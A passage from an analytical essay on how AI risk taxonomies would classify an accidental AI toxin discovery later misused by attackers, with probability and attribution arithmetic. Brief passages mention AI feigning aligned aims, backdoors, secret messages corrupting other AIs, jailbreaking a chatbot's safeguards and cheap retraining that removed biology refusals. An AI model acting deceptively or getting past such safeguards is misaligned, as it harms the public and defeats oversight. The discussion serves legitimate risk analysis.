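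Chin classifies risks along seven dimensions instead of a single set of categories. He codes the same family of weapons risks as intentional, caused by humans, and first-order, meaning that the harm comes directly from the AI and not through some earlier effect. He wrote in September 2025 that there had been no credible claims of AI suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, so he considered AI's main contribution to be making the known steps easier. The insecticide case, which is chemical, differs because the AI found something new.

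Two of Chin's codes would have to change. The intent is mixed, because the chemists wanted an insecticide and the group wanted a massacre. The order is arguably second. Chin defines second-order risks as unintended consequences of earlier effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. The first effect of the screening model was a published finding, and the attack followed from that. The attack was an unintended consequence for the company, but not for the group.

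A third code is doubtful even for ordinary weapons risks. Chin describes their effects as "internalized", meaning they mostly stay with the people involved in the activity, but the victims of a poison attack are usually bystanders. His scheme can at least record these differences, because a case can differ from the standard weapons profile in one dimension and match it in the others.

A small change to the story shows how much depends on the last step. In the right-hand column of this table, everything is the same except that one member of the group asks a commercial chatbot to explain the company's entry.

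| Scheme | The group uses no AI | The group also asks a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Neither accident nor misuse, but with structural causes | Misuse, with the same structural causes |
| Shah and colleagues | No clear area, possibly structural | Misuse |
| Grey and Segerie | No clear category, with something like an accident as amplifier | Misuse, with the same amplifier |
| Slattery and colleagues | "Other" for entity and intent, if the source describes the whole sequence | The same, but the malicious actors domain fits better |
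| Critch and Russell | "Bigger than expected" | Depends on whether one blames the toxicity model or the chatbot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, loosely, after something like an organizational failure | Malicious use |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, loosely | Malicious use |
| EU Code of Practice | Out of scope | A chemical weapons risk for the chatbot's provider, if it has signed |
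| Chin | Mixed intent, second-order | Closer to his standard weapons profile |

The chatbot may have told the group nothing its own chemist didn't know, but under several schemes, asking it one question is enough to turn an awkward case into plain misuse. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last step. It also means two almost identical attacks could appear in different parts of the same list because one group had a better chemist.

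### Death certificates and air accidents

Other fields have classified sequences of events for much longer. When somebody dies, the doctor writes down the chain of conditions that led to the death, and statisticians select one of them as the underlying cause. Under the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, they choose the disease or injury that started the train of events leading directly to death. If a patient with hepatitis B develops cirrhosis and then dies of internal bleeding, the death counts under hepatitis B. The rule is meant to help prevent deaths, because stopping the first event would have stopped everything after it.

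This rule seems to classify the case as an accidental discovery, because the screen came first and the attack came last. But it is hard to know how far back to trace the causes. The chemists would not have run the screen without a manager's approval, and the manager would not have approved it if beetles had not been destroying crops. Tracing the causes back that far would put the massacre under crop pests, a classification nobody wants.

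The WHO avoids this problem by limiting how far back the chain can go. For violent deaths, the underlying cause is the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the fatal injury. If a victim of the insecticide group died of respiratory failure caused by poisoning, and the poisoning was caused by an assault, the assault is the underlying cause. The data file came first, but it doesn't appear on the certificate because it injured nobody by itself. The same rule therefore produces opposite results depending on whether the sequence starts in the laboratory or with the release of the poison.

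The classification also separates violent deaths by intent. If a farmworker had died after spilling the compound on himself, statisticians would have recorded an accidental poisoning. A separate group of codes covers deaths in which investigators could not establish the intent. This group is narrower than the MIT repository's "Other", because it excludes cases in which everybody knows that one person meant no harm and another did.

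Aviation investigators can assign several categories to one event, using a common list developed by the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American group of regulators and companies. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, investigators record both an engine failure and a loss of control in flight. They can also combine a technical category with the one for criminal acts and other security matters.

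Someone who coded the insecticide case this way would record an accidental discovery, a release of dangerous information and a deliberate attack in one file, without having to decide which was the real cause. The file could also show the order of events, and readers interested in either laboratories or terrorism would find it.

The difficulty returns when someone charts the cases, because adding up the labels would count one attack with three labels as three attacks. Boeing's annual summary of jet accidents avoids this by giving each fatal accident one principal category when it shows deaths by type. The people who make the chart still have to choose that category, but the other categories remain in the underlying records, so someone who disagrees can make a different chart.

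Aviation coders also benefit from classifying events that have already happened, usually with an investigator's report to consult. Most entries in lists of AI risks describe things that might happen, often in a sentence or two. An entry consisting only of "AI could lead to new chemical weapons" might refer to the insecticide company, a terrorist with a chatbot or a government laboratory, so a coder who wanted to assign several categories would not know which to choose.

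## Whether to count it as a separate source or as a driver of misuse

Few of the people who made these lists had anything like the insecticide case in mind, so the case fits the lists badly. Someone starting a new list could give accidental discovery its own entry as a source of risk or mention it under misuse as a driver. The choice may depend on what the list is for.

Nobody seems to have defended either choice at length for a case like this one, so one has to piece the arguments together, partly from writers who were discussing other topics.

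### The case for a separate source

1. A danger deserves its own heading if preventing it takes measures that the other headings don't suggest.
2. Screening users for bad intent catches nobody at the discovery stage, because the people there mean no harm.
3. The danger grows with the amount of research, even if the number of attackers stays the same.
4. Some accidental discoveries could do harm without any malice.
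5. Therefore accidental discovery deserves its own heading.

The claim about the amount of research draws on *ASI existential risk* (2025), where the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that superhuman AI could quickly uncover dangers that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find. The claim about harm without malice draws on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The rest is a reconstruction, although Shah and colleagues also group risks by the precautions that work against them.

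People often sort dangers by their remedies. The LessWrong essay *alignment is not all you need* lists separate responses for malfunctions, misuse and misalignment, and in its account malfunctions largely resolve themselves as AI systems become more competent. Greater competence would not help with accidental discovery, since the insecticide model worked as intended and a better one would have found more poisons.

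One could object that this way of sorting produces too many headings. Preventing poisonings with stolen chemicals takes different precautions from preventing poisonings with bought ones, but the two don't need separate headings. A defender could answer that a new heading is worth adding only when the people who could prevent the harm would otherwise not realize that it concerned them. For example, a chemist looking for insecticides has little reason to read a chapter about terrorists using chatbots.

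Work on mirror bacteria shows what prevention at the discovery stage can look like. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Nielsen recounts that researchers had pursued some basic elements of the idea out of curiosity, so a check for bad intent would not have identified them. Many of them then published a joint warning in *Science* and gave up the work.

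Still, once somebody has recognized the danger, controls on suppliers and care for victims work no matter where the attacker got the idea. If a compound is new, the people who found it are best placed to warn suppliers and hospitals before an attacker acts. So the premise holds, but it shows only that measures against misuse are incomplete.

If AI-accelerated science produces ten times as many findings, it will produce about ten times as many dangerous ones, other things being equal. But an attacker needs only one weapon and would presumably choose the best available. If dangerous findings arrive in random order and an attacker can rank them by usefulness, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, a new best appears about five times in the first 100 findings and only a little over two more times in the next 900.

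The danger therefore probably grows more slowly than the number of findings. It would grow faster if AI reached kinds of compounds that people would never have tried, because later findings would then tend to be worse than earlier ones. Defenders also have to deal with every finding, since an antidote to one poison may not work against another.

A supporter of the driver view would reply that a driver of misuse increases the harm without being a separate source of it, just as dry summers increase the damage from arson without being a separate kind of fire. That seems right. But an analyst who counts only attackers will miss part of the trend, which is a reason to track accidental discoveries somewhere, though not necessarily under their own heading.

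A better reason for giving accidental discovery its own heading is that it can lead to harm without malice. In the early 2000s, researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal while trying to make mice infertile. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) mentions the concern that a similar modification could make human smallpox as deadly. If a finding like this concerned a human virus, someone could release the virus on purpose, but it could also escape from a laboratory that only wanted to check the result, and a misuse heading would not cover the escape.

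One could count the escape as an accident and the attack as misuse, with the finding as a driver of both. This avoids a new heading, but it means giving up the claim that accidental discovery drives only misuse.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom gives the fullest case for treating discovery itself as the hazard. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Because Bostrom counts scientific ideas as technology, a published finding could be a black ball.

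As an example, Bostrom imagines that Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, students will try to guess the reason, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will rediscover it anyway. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that we were lucky, because nobody knew this beforehand.

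Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law or solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

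He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which differ in what the people involved want.

| Type | What the technology does | What people want | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups | A few want destruction | Nuclear bombs that almost anyone can make |
| 2a | Gives powerful actors a reason to cause mass destruction | Leaders want safety or some other advantage | An arms race in which striking first is safe |
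| 2b | Gives a great many people a reason to do something slightly harmful | People want ordinary things, such as money or convenience | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | Carries a hidden risk of destroying civilization by accident | Nobody wants destruction | A physics experiment that turns out to destroy the planet |

A discovery that reaches an attacker would be Type 1 if the weapon were destructive enough. The insecticide compound doesn't qualify, because poisoning a billion people one release at a time would be almost impossible. Bostrom explains that the more destructive a single attack is, the less easy it has to be to count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions after one release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years in its present condition.

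A hypothetical example shows why he dates the vulnerability from the discovery. Suppose 10,000 groups could make such an agent and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 63%. If only one group could make it, the chance would be 0.01%. The discovery raises the risk by giving more groups the means, even if none of them has become more malicious.

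The calculation also gives zero if nobody wants to use the weapon, so it doesn't show that the discovery matters more than the attackers. Bostrom's definition of Type 1 mentions both, and under it devastation is extremely likely because of what the apocalyptic residual would do, given the default condition. Someone who regards discovery as a driver of misuse could accept all of this.

Only Type 0 needs no attacker and no bad incentives. Bostrom illustrates it with two calculations by nuclear scientists. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and further calculations showed that it wouldn't. In 1954 scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the mistake had been in the calculation about the atmosphere instead, a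 nuclear explosion would have killed everyone without any misuse.

Bostrom applies the Type 0 category strictly. If the scientists had known of a 1% chance of disaster and gone ahead because they feared a German bomb, he would blame the arms race and classify the case as Type 2a. By the same standard, a laboratory that skipped safety checks to publish before its rivals would not be a clear example of Type 0.

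His argument supports a heading for dangerous discoveries of every kind, not just accidental ones, because a black ball is equally dangerous if somebody was looking for it. A defender of the narrower heading could reply that accidental findings are more likely to be published, since people who look for weapons usually keep them secret and people who look for insecticides usually publish. That is a good reason to pay special attention to accidental findings, but it depends on whether a discovery is published, not on whether it was accidental.

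Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. Nielsen thinks that if institutions stay as they are, scientists will probably someday find a "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple and cheap method that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He admits that he offers no detailed argument for this. He thinks physicists and chemists find it easier to believe than economists do because they have a better sense of how much power is hidden in matter.

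He also concedes that the same finding can be disastrous or harmless depending on its surroundings, which weakens the case for treating discovery itself as the hazard. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a missile is much less dangerous if somebody has already built a good missile shield. The exceptions would be recipes that no defence could stop. For these, the only protection may be to avoid the branch of science that leads to them, and discovery would be the decisive step.

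### The case for an upstream driver

1. On the discovery-to-misuse route, nobody comes to harm until somebody deliberately causes it.
2. A list of risks should contain each possible catastrophe once, and a separate heading for accidental discovery invites people to count this one twice.
3. There is already a name, "risk factor", for something that makes other risks worse.
4. Therefore accidental discovery belongs under misuse as a driver, not beside it as a separate source.

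The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of an existential risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020). The other premises, and the use of his idea to reach this conclusion, are reconstructions.

The premise about deliberate harm is true by definition, since the route ends with someone who uses the finding on purpose. But it doesn't follow that misuse is the only source of the risk, because misuse also requires a capability. Poisoning a city, for example, takes both a person who wants to do it and knowledge of a suitable poison.

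A supporter of the driver view could argue that an attacker who lacks the insecticide compound can use another poison, whereas the compound needs an attacker to become a weapon. This argument works well for chemical weapons but is much weaker for a pathogen worse than any known one, because the attacker would have no substitute. The driver view therefore has more support in small attacks than in catastrophes, which are the focus of most lists of AI risks.

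ISO 31000 doesn't settle the matter, because its definition of a risk source includes anything that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", which covers both the compound and the attacker. People who favour the driver view can accept this and still call the compound a driver, but they shouldn't claim that accidental discovery isn't a risk source.

The warning about double counting is fair, but it doesn't favour misuse over accidental discovery, because listing the attack under either one alone would avoid counting it twice. The better reason to choose misuse is that most other attacks are already there. Someone who wants to know the total risk from malicious people would be misled if a list put some of their attacks elsewhere because of how they got their weapons.

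Ord took his idea from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease divide ill health among causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. *Existential risk factor*, an online reference entry that cites his book, defines an existential risk factor as one that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Its opposite, a security factor, decreases that probability.

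He measures a factor's contribution by subtracting one probability from another:

contribution = total risk at the factor's present level − total risk at the factor's minimum

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, or 16.7%, and thinks ending such war might remove as much as a tenth of it. Great-power war would then contribute up to 1.7 percentage points, even though most of those catastrophes would be listed under another cause, such as engineered pandemics or AI.

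Applying this to accidental discovery requires choosing a minimum. If the minimum is no accidental discoveries at all, scientists would have to stop most research, and the world would lose new vaccines as well as new poisons. The total risk might rise, which would make accidental discovery's contribution negative. A more useful minimum is a world in which research continues but nobody publishes a dangerous accidental finding before an expert has reviewed it. A government or a journal could reduce the difference between that world and ours.

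A critic could still object that "driver" covers too much. The insecticide group learned chemistry at school and found the file on the internet, so education and the internet would count as drivers of the attack too. Ord's measure partly answers this because it is based on total risk. A world with minimal education would have fewer people able to make poisons, but it would also have fewer doctors and toxicologists, and would probably be no safer. It makes sense for a practical list to include only drivers that somebody could reduce without giving up much else. The data file would qualify, because leaving out one row sacrifices little, but education would not, because reducing it would mean closing schools.

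Ord's idea fits the conclusion imperfectly, because his measure concerns total risk, which includes escapes from laboratories that repeat a dangerous experiment as well as deliberate attacks. If accidental discovery is a risk factor in his sense, it isn't specifically a driver of misuse. A list faithful to his idea would put it in a separate table of factors, as public health researchers do with smoking, rather than in a footnote to one of the headings.

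### Recording every stage

Somebody could also decline to choose and record the whole sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take roughly this approach to existential risk from AI. They trace a pathway from an initial failure or harmful use, through its spread, to the point where society can no longer recover, and look for the barriers that might stop it at each transition. Adapted to accidental discovery, their argument would run as follows:

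1. Each step of a sequence needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.
2. A single label hides the steps that it doesn't name.
3. Therefore an analyst should record every step and avoid choosing one label for the whole.

The first premise is Sienicki and Sienicki's, and the other two are a reconstruction. The first is hard to dispute, because even good evidence that AI systems find toxic compounds by chance doesn't show whether terrorists read chemistry data sets. Many alarming stories about AI are convincing only if the reader doesn't notice such gaps.

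But splitting a story into steps can make it look less likely than it is. Someone who gives each of six steps a 50% chance and multiplies them gets 1.6%. That is correct only if each estimate assumes that the previous steps have happened. An unusually dangerous finding, for instance, might be more likely than an ordinary one to attract attackers once it is public. The 1.6% also covers only one route to the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a pathway may begin at a later stage, and that blocking one transition doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen until someone has examined the alternatives.

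A label hides information, as the second premise says, but people use labels because they need something short. A minister who has to divide money between laboratory safety and counterterrorism can't do much with a record of six steps and no totals. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this difficulty because they do not estimate the probability of extinction, but a forecaster can't avoid it. She could keep the full record and derive a label from it when she needs one, provided she says which rule she used.

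### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo wants to remove one of the categories that cause the trouble. In a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. All the premises are his:

1. AI systems are turning from tools into agents, so people who misuse one will mostly tell it to go off and do something by itself.
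2. After that instruction, the AI will behave much as it would if it had chosen the harmful aim, and much of the same technical work guards against both.
3. For governments, it matters more which actors are involved than whether a human or an AI started it.
4. Therefore people should drop the distinction and think about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that are trying to grab power illegitimately.

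The premise about agents describes many future attacks better than it does the insecticide case, in which the group never used AI. It does help with the case of the agent that searched for the worst poisons in order to protect farmers. Under Ngo's proposal, nobody would have to decide whether a malicious user had suggested such a search or the agent had thought of it alone. But the agent and its honest employer weren't trying to grab power, so they wouldn't count as a misaligned coalition either.

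Ngo supports the technical premise with several parallels. Developers need to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse, and they can use many of the same tools for both. An AI that only pretends to share its developer's aims resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that suddenly changes its behavior. Secret messages that one AI uses to corrupt another resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards.

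Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to keep misalignment and misuse separate. They argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious person can do more with a system that reliably follows orders, though they think some techniques could in principle avoid this. If the two risks do trade off, an analyst who merges them could report progress when one had only replaced the other. Ngo could reply that his category contains both, so a technique that made a terrorist's AI more obedient would not count as progress. That works if the analyst estimates both effects, but to do so she still has to distinguish misalignment from misuse.

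Ngo's claim about governments is the most useful one for accidental discovery. He points out that states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, although people treat bioweapons as a problem of terrorists with open AI models. A state will have AI whether or not developers release it openly, and openness may help everyone else defend themselves. If the main threat is a state that has already found the insecticide compound on its own, publishing the entry might even help by alerting hospitals elsewhere.

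The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises the same difficulty more generally. Some ways advanced AI could go badly call for more control, such as restricting access to the best models, and a measure that helps against one may make another worse. This supports Ngo's attention to the size of the actor, but one could record the actor's size without giving up any other category. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that pathways can interact, but that this is not a reason to merge them.

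The definition of a coalition is also too narrow for some of Ngo's own examples. He lists terrorist groups, but a group that only wants to kill people is not obviously trying to grab power. The chemists who published the finding are also outside whichever coalition does the harm. His proposal merges two kinds of wrongdoer, but accidental discovery is hard to classify because one of the parties involved did nothing wrong on purpose.

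### When no attacker reads the finding

Suppose the insecticide company publishes its file as before, but no attacker ever opens it. An AI developer collects the file along with billions of other pages and trains a chatbot on them. Two years later, a man who wants to poison people gets past the chatbot's safeguards, and it suggests the compound. He has never heard of the company, and the developer doesn't know the entry exists.

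This case is hypothetical. A language model might retain little from a single row, because models reproduce facts more reliably when those facts appear many times in their training data. But a chatbot that can search the web might find the row while answering the man, with much the same result.

Nielsen discusses a related doubt about why anyone would need AI if they could put the same information together with Google. He thinks this was a reasonable response to early systems, but notes that combining knowledge from the literature is much of what an outstanding scientist does. He also reports the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen argues that a chatbot's refusals might therefore not stop a determined attacker.

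The driver view seems to fit this case, because the man misuses AI by causing harm against the developer's wishes, and the entry made his attack easier. But an investigator would find only a conversation with a chatbot and would have no reason to look for a chemical company, so the driver would probably never appear in the record. Researchers could still estimate the effect of such data by comparing models trained with and without it, much as Ord compares risk with and without a factor. The Evo 2 experiment made this kind of comparison and showed that further training on human viruses improved a model's predictions about them, but it measured the model's abilities, not the risk of an attack.

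A separate heading would at least remind people that the chemists played a part. But the argument that prevention differs is weaker here, because the attacker now has to get past an AI company that can check its users and train its model to refuse requests for poisons. The company can refuse a request from someone who says he wants to kill people without knowing about the entry, but it would need to know about it if he pretended to be a toxicologist and asked only about insecticides that had failed.

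Counting accidental discovery as a separate source works less well if no single entry in the file is dangerous and the model combines thousands of harmless results into a new poison. The dangerous finding then first appears when the model answers a man who is looking for a weapon, so the discovery is deliberate. Someone who saw only the answer might be unable to tell whether the model had repeated an accidental discovery or made a new one on request.

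If the man wanted power, Ngo would treat him and the chatbot as members of one coalition. This avoids having to decide which of them thought of the compound, which the transcript might not show anyway. But the coalition doesn't exist until the conversation starts, so Ngo's proposal gives nobody a reason to ask what was in the training data.

Recording every stage works best here, because an analyst can add a step in which a developer trains a model on the file. The added step shows that the developer could also have prevented the attack, perhaps by having someone check chemical data before using it. But this step would have the least evidence behind it. The analyst would have to record the source of the chatbot's suggestion as "unknown" unless the developer had kept a copy of its training data and somebody had searched it for the compound.

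## What the choice does to the arithmetic of risk

A forecaster who records every stage of a sequence still has to calculate totals, and she could count an attack that began with an accidental discovery in several ways. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice matters.

Suppose AI-accelerated science produces ten dangerous accidental discoveries in some period, and scientists publish five of them. Catastrophe can then happen in three ways.

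| Route | What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Somebody deliberately uses a published accidental discovery | 5 findings × 0.2% | 0.010 |
| A | An accidental discovery causes a catastrophe that nobody intended, for example when a virus escapes | 10 findings × 0.02% | 0.002 |
| M | Attackers look for the knowledge they need themselves, and use it | Assumed | 0.020 |

Route D is the discovery-to-misuse route. The three probabilities add up to 0.032, or 3.2%. The sum slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because more than one could happen in the same period. If they are independent, that chance is about 0.0317, so the sum is close enough for probabilities this small.

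The 0.2% in route D covers several steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of steps that must all succeed. A hostile group might have a 10% chance of learning about a given finding, a 10% chance of then making the weapon, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, which comes to 0.2%. When either of two ways is enough, the paper uses 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances of each way succeeding. If the group had a 6% chance of finding the entry in a data file and a 4% chance of getting it from a chatbot, its chance of learning about it one way or the other would be about 10%.

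### Four ways to count route D

The forecaster has two headings, accident and misuse. Routes A and M each fit one heading, but she has to decide what to do with route D.

| Where route D goes | Accident | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under accident, with accidental discovery as a separate source | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Under misuse, with accidental discovery as an upstream driver | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
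| Under both | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Under neither | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

The first two totals are correct, but the accident figure is six times as high in the first row as in the second. A government that divided $100 million between the two headings in proportion to their risk would spend $37.5 million on accidents in the first case and about $6 million in the second, although the danger is the same in both.

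The third total is 31% too high and the fourth is 31% too low. Careful people could make either mistake. If one team estimates accidents and another estimates misuse, and each includes everything that fits its heading, both will include route D, and neither figure would look wrong on its own.

Route D can also go uncounted if both teams use narrow definitions. If the misuse team counts only misuse of AI, as Anterola and colleagues do, and the accident team counts only escapes and malfunctions, neither will count a group that only read a data file.

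The forecaster can avoid both mistakes by estimating the routes first and assigning them to headings afterwards. Anterola and colleagues already add up expected harm one attack pathway at a time. She can also subtract D once from the inflated total, but only if she has both teams' figures and a separate estimate of D.

The size of the mistake depends on how likely route D is. If its probability were 0.001 instead of 0.010, counting it twice would raise the total by only about 4%. Someone who thinks terrorists rarely learn anything from chemistry data sets therefore has little reason to care about the label.

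### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of a risk that would disappear without that cause. Ord's measure of a risk factor uses the same subtraction but gives the result in percentage points.

Removing accidental discovery would eliminate routes D and A and reduce the risk from 0.032 to 0.020, so its attributable fraction is (0.032 − 0.020) / 0.032, or 37.5%. Removing deliberate actors would eliminate routes D and M and reduce the risk from 0.032 to 0.002, so their attributable fraction is about 94%. The two fractions add up to 131% because both count route D.

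This follows from route D needing both causes, though it looks like a mistake. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a general model of such cases in 1976. *Educational note* explains that he saw diseases as the result of combinations of "component causes" that are sufficient only when they act together. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats his example of cholera, which drinking contaminated water doesn't cause unless other factors are also present. If any necessary part of a combination is missing, that combination does not produce the disease.

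Route D requires both the published finding and the attacker. Removing either prevents the catastrophe, so the same 31% of the risk counts fully toward each. Epidemiologists have argued about whether such fractions can add up to more than 100%. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* cites Rowe, Powell and Flegal (2004) for the view that this is acceptable, because several factors can contribute to one case of a disease. This seems right as long as nobody treats the fractions as shares of a whole. *Population attributable fraction* points out that the fraction for two exposures together should be smaller than the sum of the separate ones, because people exposed to both should not count twice. In the example, removing both accidental discovery and deliberate actors would remove 100% of the risk.

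The overlap helps with prevention. The Canadian study *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that a heart attack may be due to smoking, lack of exercise and a poor diet at once, which gives doctors several ways to prevent it. Similarly, withholding the finding or stopping the group could prevent route D.

Risk can be divided among routes so that the shares sum to 100%, which isn't possible with causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of combinations instead of single exposures, and these weights always sum to 100%. In the example, the same principle gives route D 31% of the risk, route A 6% and route M 63%.

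This changes how the four rows in the earlier table can be read. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* distinguishes categorical attribution, which assigns each loss to a single cause, from counterfactual attribution, which compares the actual burden with what it would be in another scenario. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* warns that categorical attribution creates the illusion that removing a cause would remove exactly the losses assigned to it.

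Both rows with correct totals understate the effect of removing one source of risk. In the driver row, the accident figure is 0.002, but removing accidental discovery would lower the risk by 0.012. In the separate-source row, the misuse figure is 0.020, but removing deliberate actors would lower the risk by 0.030. The row that counts D twice shows both reductions correctly, but its total is wrong.

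Even a correct attributable fraction isn't enough to decide what to do. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that better statistics can't fix this, because the meaning of the figure depends on which specific interventions could bring about the reduction. No government can remove all deliberate actors. Suppose one could either stop 10% of them, which would lower the risk by 0.003, or pay for a review that kept 60% of dangerous accidental discoveries out of print, which would lower it by 0.006. The review would reduce the risk by twice as much, although deliberate actors have by far the larger attributable fraction.

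The review might do less in practice. If a third of the attacks it prevented took place anyway with some other weapon, it would lower the risk by only 0.004. It would also come too late for findings already online. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* makes a similar distinction between attributable burden, which people could have avoided if past exposure had been different, and avoidable burden, which they can still prevent by changing exposure now. If two of the five findings were already public, perfect secrecy from now on would avoid at most 0.006 of route D's 0.010.

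### Splitting route D between its causes

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, can give each cause a single figure with no overlap. Epidemiologists have used it to divide disease among causes such as smoking and different kinds of cholesterol. *Shapley values an introductory example* describes each participant's value as its average counterfactual impact over all the orders in which the participants could have come together, and with two causes there are only two orders to average.

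| Order | Accidental discovery adds | Deliberate actors add |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery first, then actors | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Actors first, then discovery | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.007 | 0.025 |

If discovery comes first, it adds only accidents (A), and the actors then add D and M. If the actors come first, they add M, and discovery then adds A and D. These two orders exactly reproduce the driver and separate-source rows. The Shapley split of 0.007 and 0.025 is halfway between them because it gives each cause half of route D.

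One could try to choose the correct order instead of averaging. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the total among risk factors according to a sequence the analyst specifies. This makes sense when one factor clearly leads to the next. But in the insecticide case it isn't obvious which cause comes first, because the group may have wanted to kill people for years before the chemists ran their screen.

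The Shapley split is fair in that it favours neither side, and its two figures add up to the correct total, but it is much less useful to a policymaker. Ending accidental discovery would lower the risk by 0.012 if there were still attackers and by 0.002 if there weren't, not by the 0.007 that the split assigns to it. The split also leaves out what a measure would cost and how likely it is to work, so a policymaker can't use it to choose between paying for the review and paying for more police.

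Each cause's share of the risk also depends on how many causes the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst counts the decision to publish as a third cause. Route D now needs all three, so each gets a third of its risk. Accidental discovery falls from 0.007 to about 0.005, deliberate actors fall from 0.025 to about 0.023, and publication gets 0.003, but the total risk is still 0.032. "Shapley values an introductory example" acknowledges this sort of problem and says there is no mathematically "correct" way of assigning credit.

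### Ten times as many discoveries

Now suppose AI multiplies the number of dangerous accidental discoveries by ten, so scientists make 100 and publish 50. The chance that each one leads to catastrophe stays the same. Route M also stays at 0.020 to keep the example simple, although AI would presumably help people who look for weapons too.

If the routes simply add, D rises from 0.010 to 0.100 and A from 0.002 to 0.020, for a total of 0.140. Adding is a rougher approximation here than before because larger probabilities overlap more. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.131.

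The label now matters much more. If the forecaster treats accidental discovery as a separate source, she reports 0.120 for accidents and 0.020 for misuse. If she treats it as a driver, she reports the reverse. A minister would conclude from the first list that he should worry mainly about laboratories, and from the second that he should worry mainly about terrorists. If she counted D under both headings, her total would be 71% too high, compared with 31% before.

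### When attackers are scarce

The calculation above assumes that each new finding brings its own chance of an attack. If very few groups want to commit mass murder, most findings will never meet a willing attacker, and a group that has one good weapon gains little from the next. A formula for this case is

D = a[1 − (1 − q)^k]

Here *a* is the chance that a group willing and able to carry out such an attack exists during the period, *k* is the number of published findings, and *q* is the chance that a given finding gives the group what it needs for a catastrophe. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one finding does.

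Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.04. A single finding then has a 0.2% chance of leading to a catastrophic attack, just as before. With five findings, D is about 0.009. With 50, it is about 0.044, so ten times as many findings produce less than five times the risk. D cannot exceed 0.05, the chance that the group exists, however many findings there are.

| | Original case | Tenfold, routes add | Tenfold, attackers scarce |
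|---|---|---|---|
| Route D | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Route A | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Route M | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.084 |
| Accident heading if D is there | 0.012 | 0.120 | 0.064 |
| Accident heading if D is under misuse | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Route A still rises tenfold in the last column, because a virus can escape without an attacker. Accidents in the strict sense therefore make up a larger share of what accidental discovery causes. An analyst who treated discovery only as a driver of misuse would miss more of the danger in this world than in the original one.

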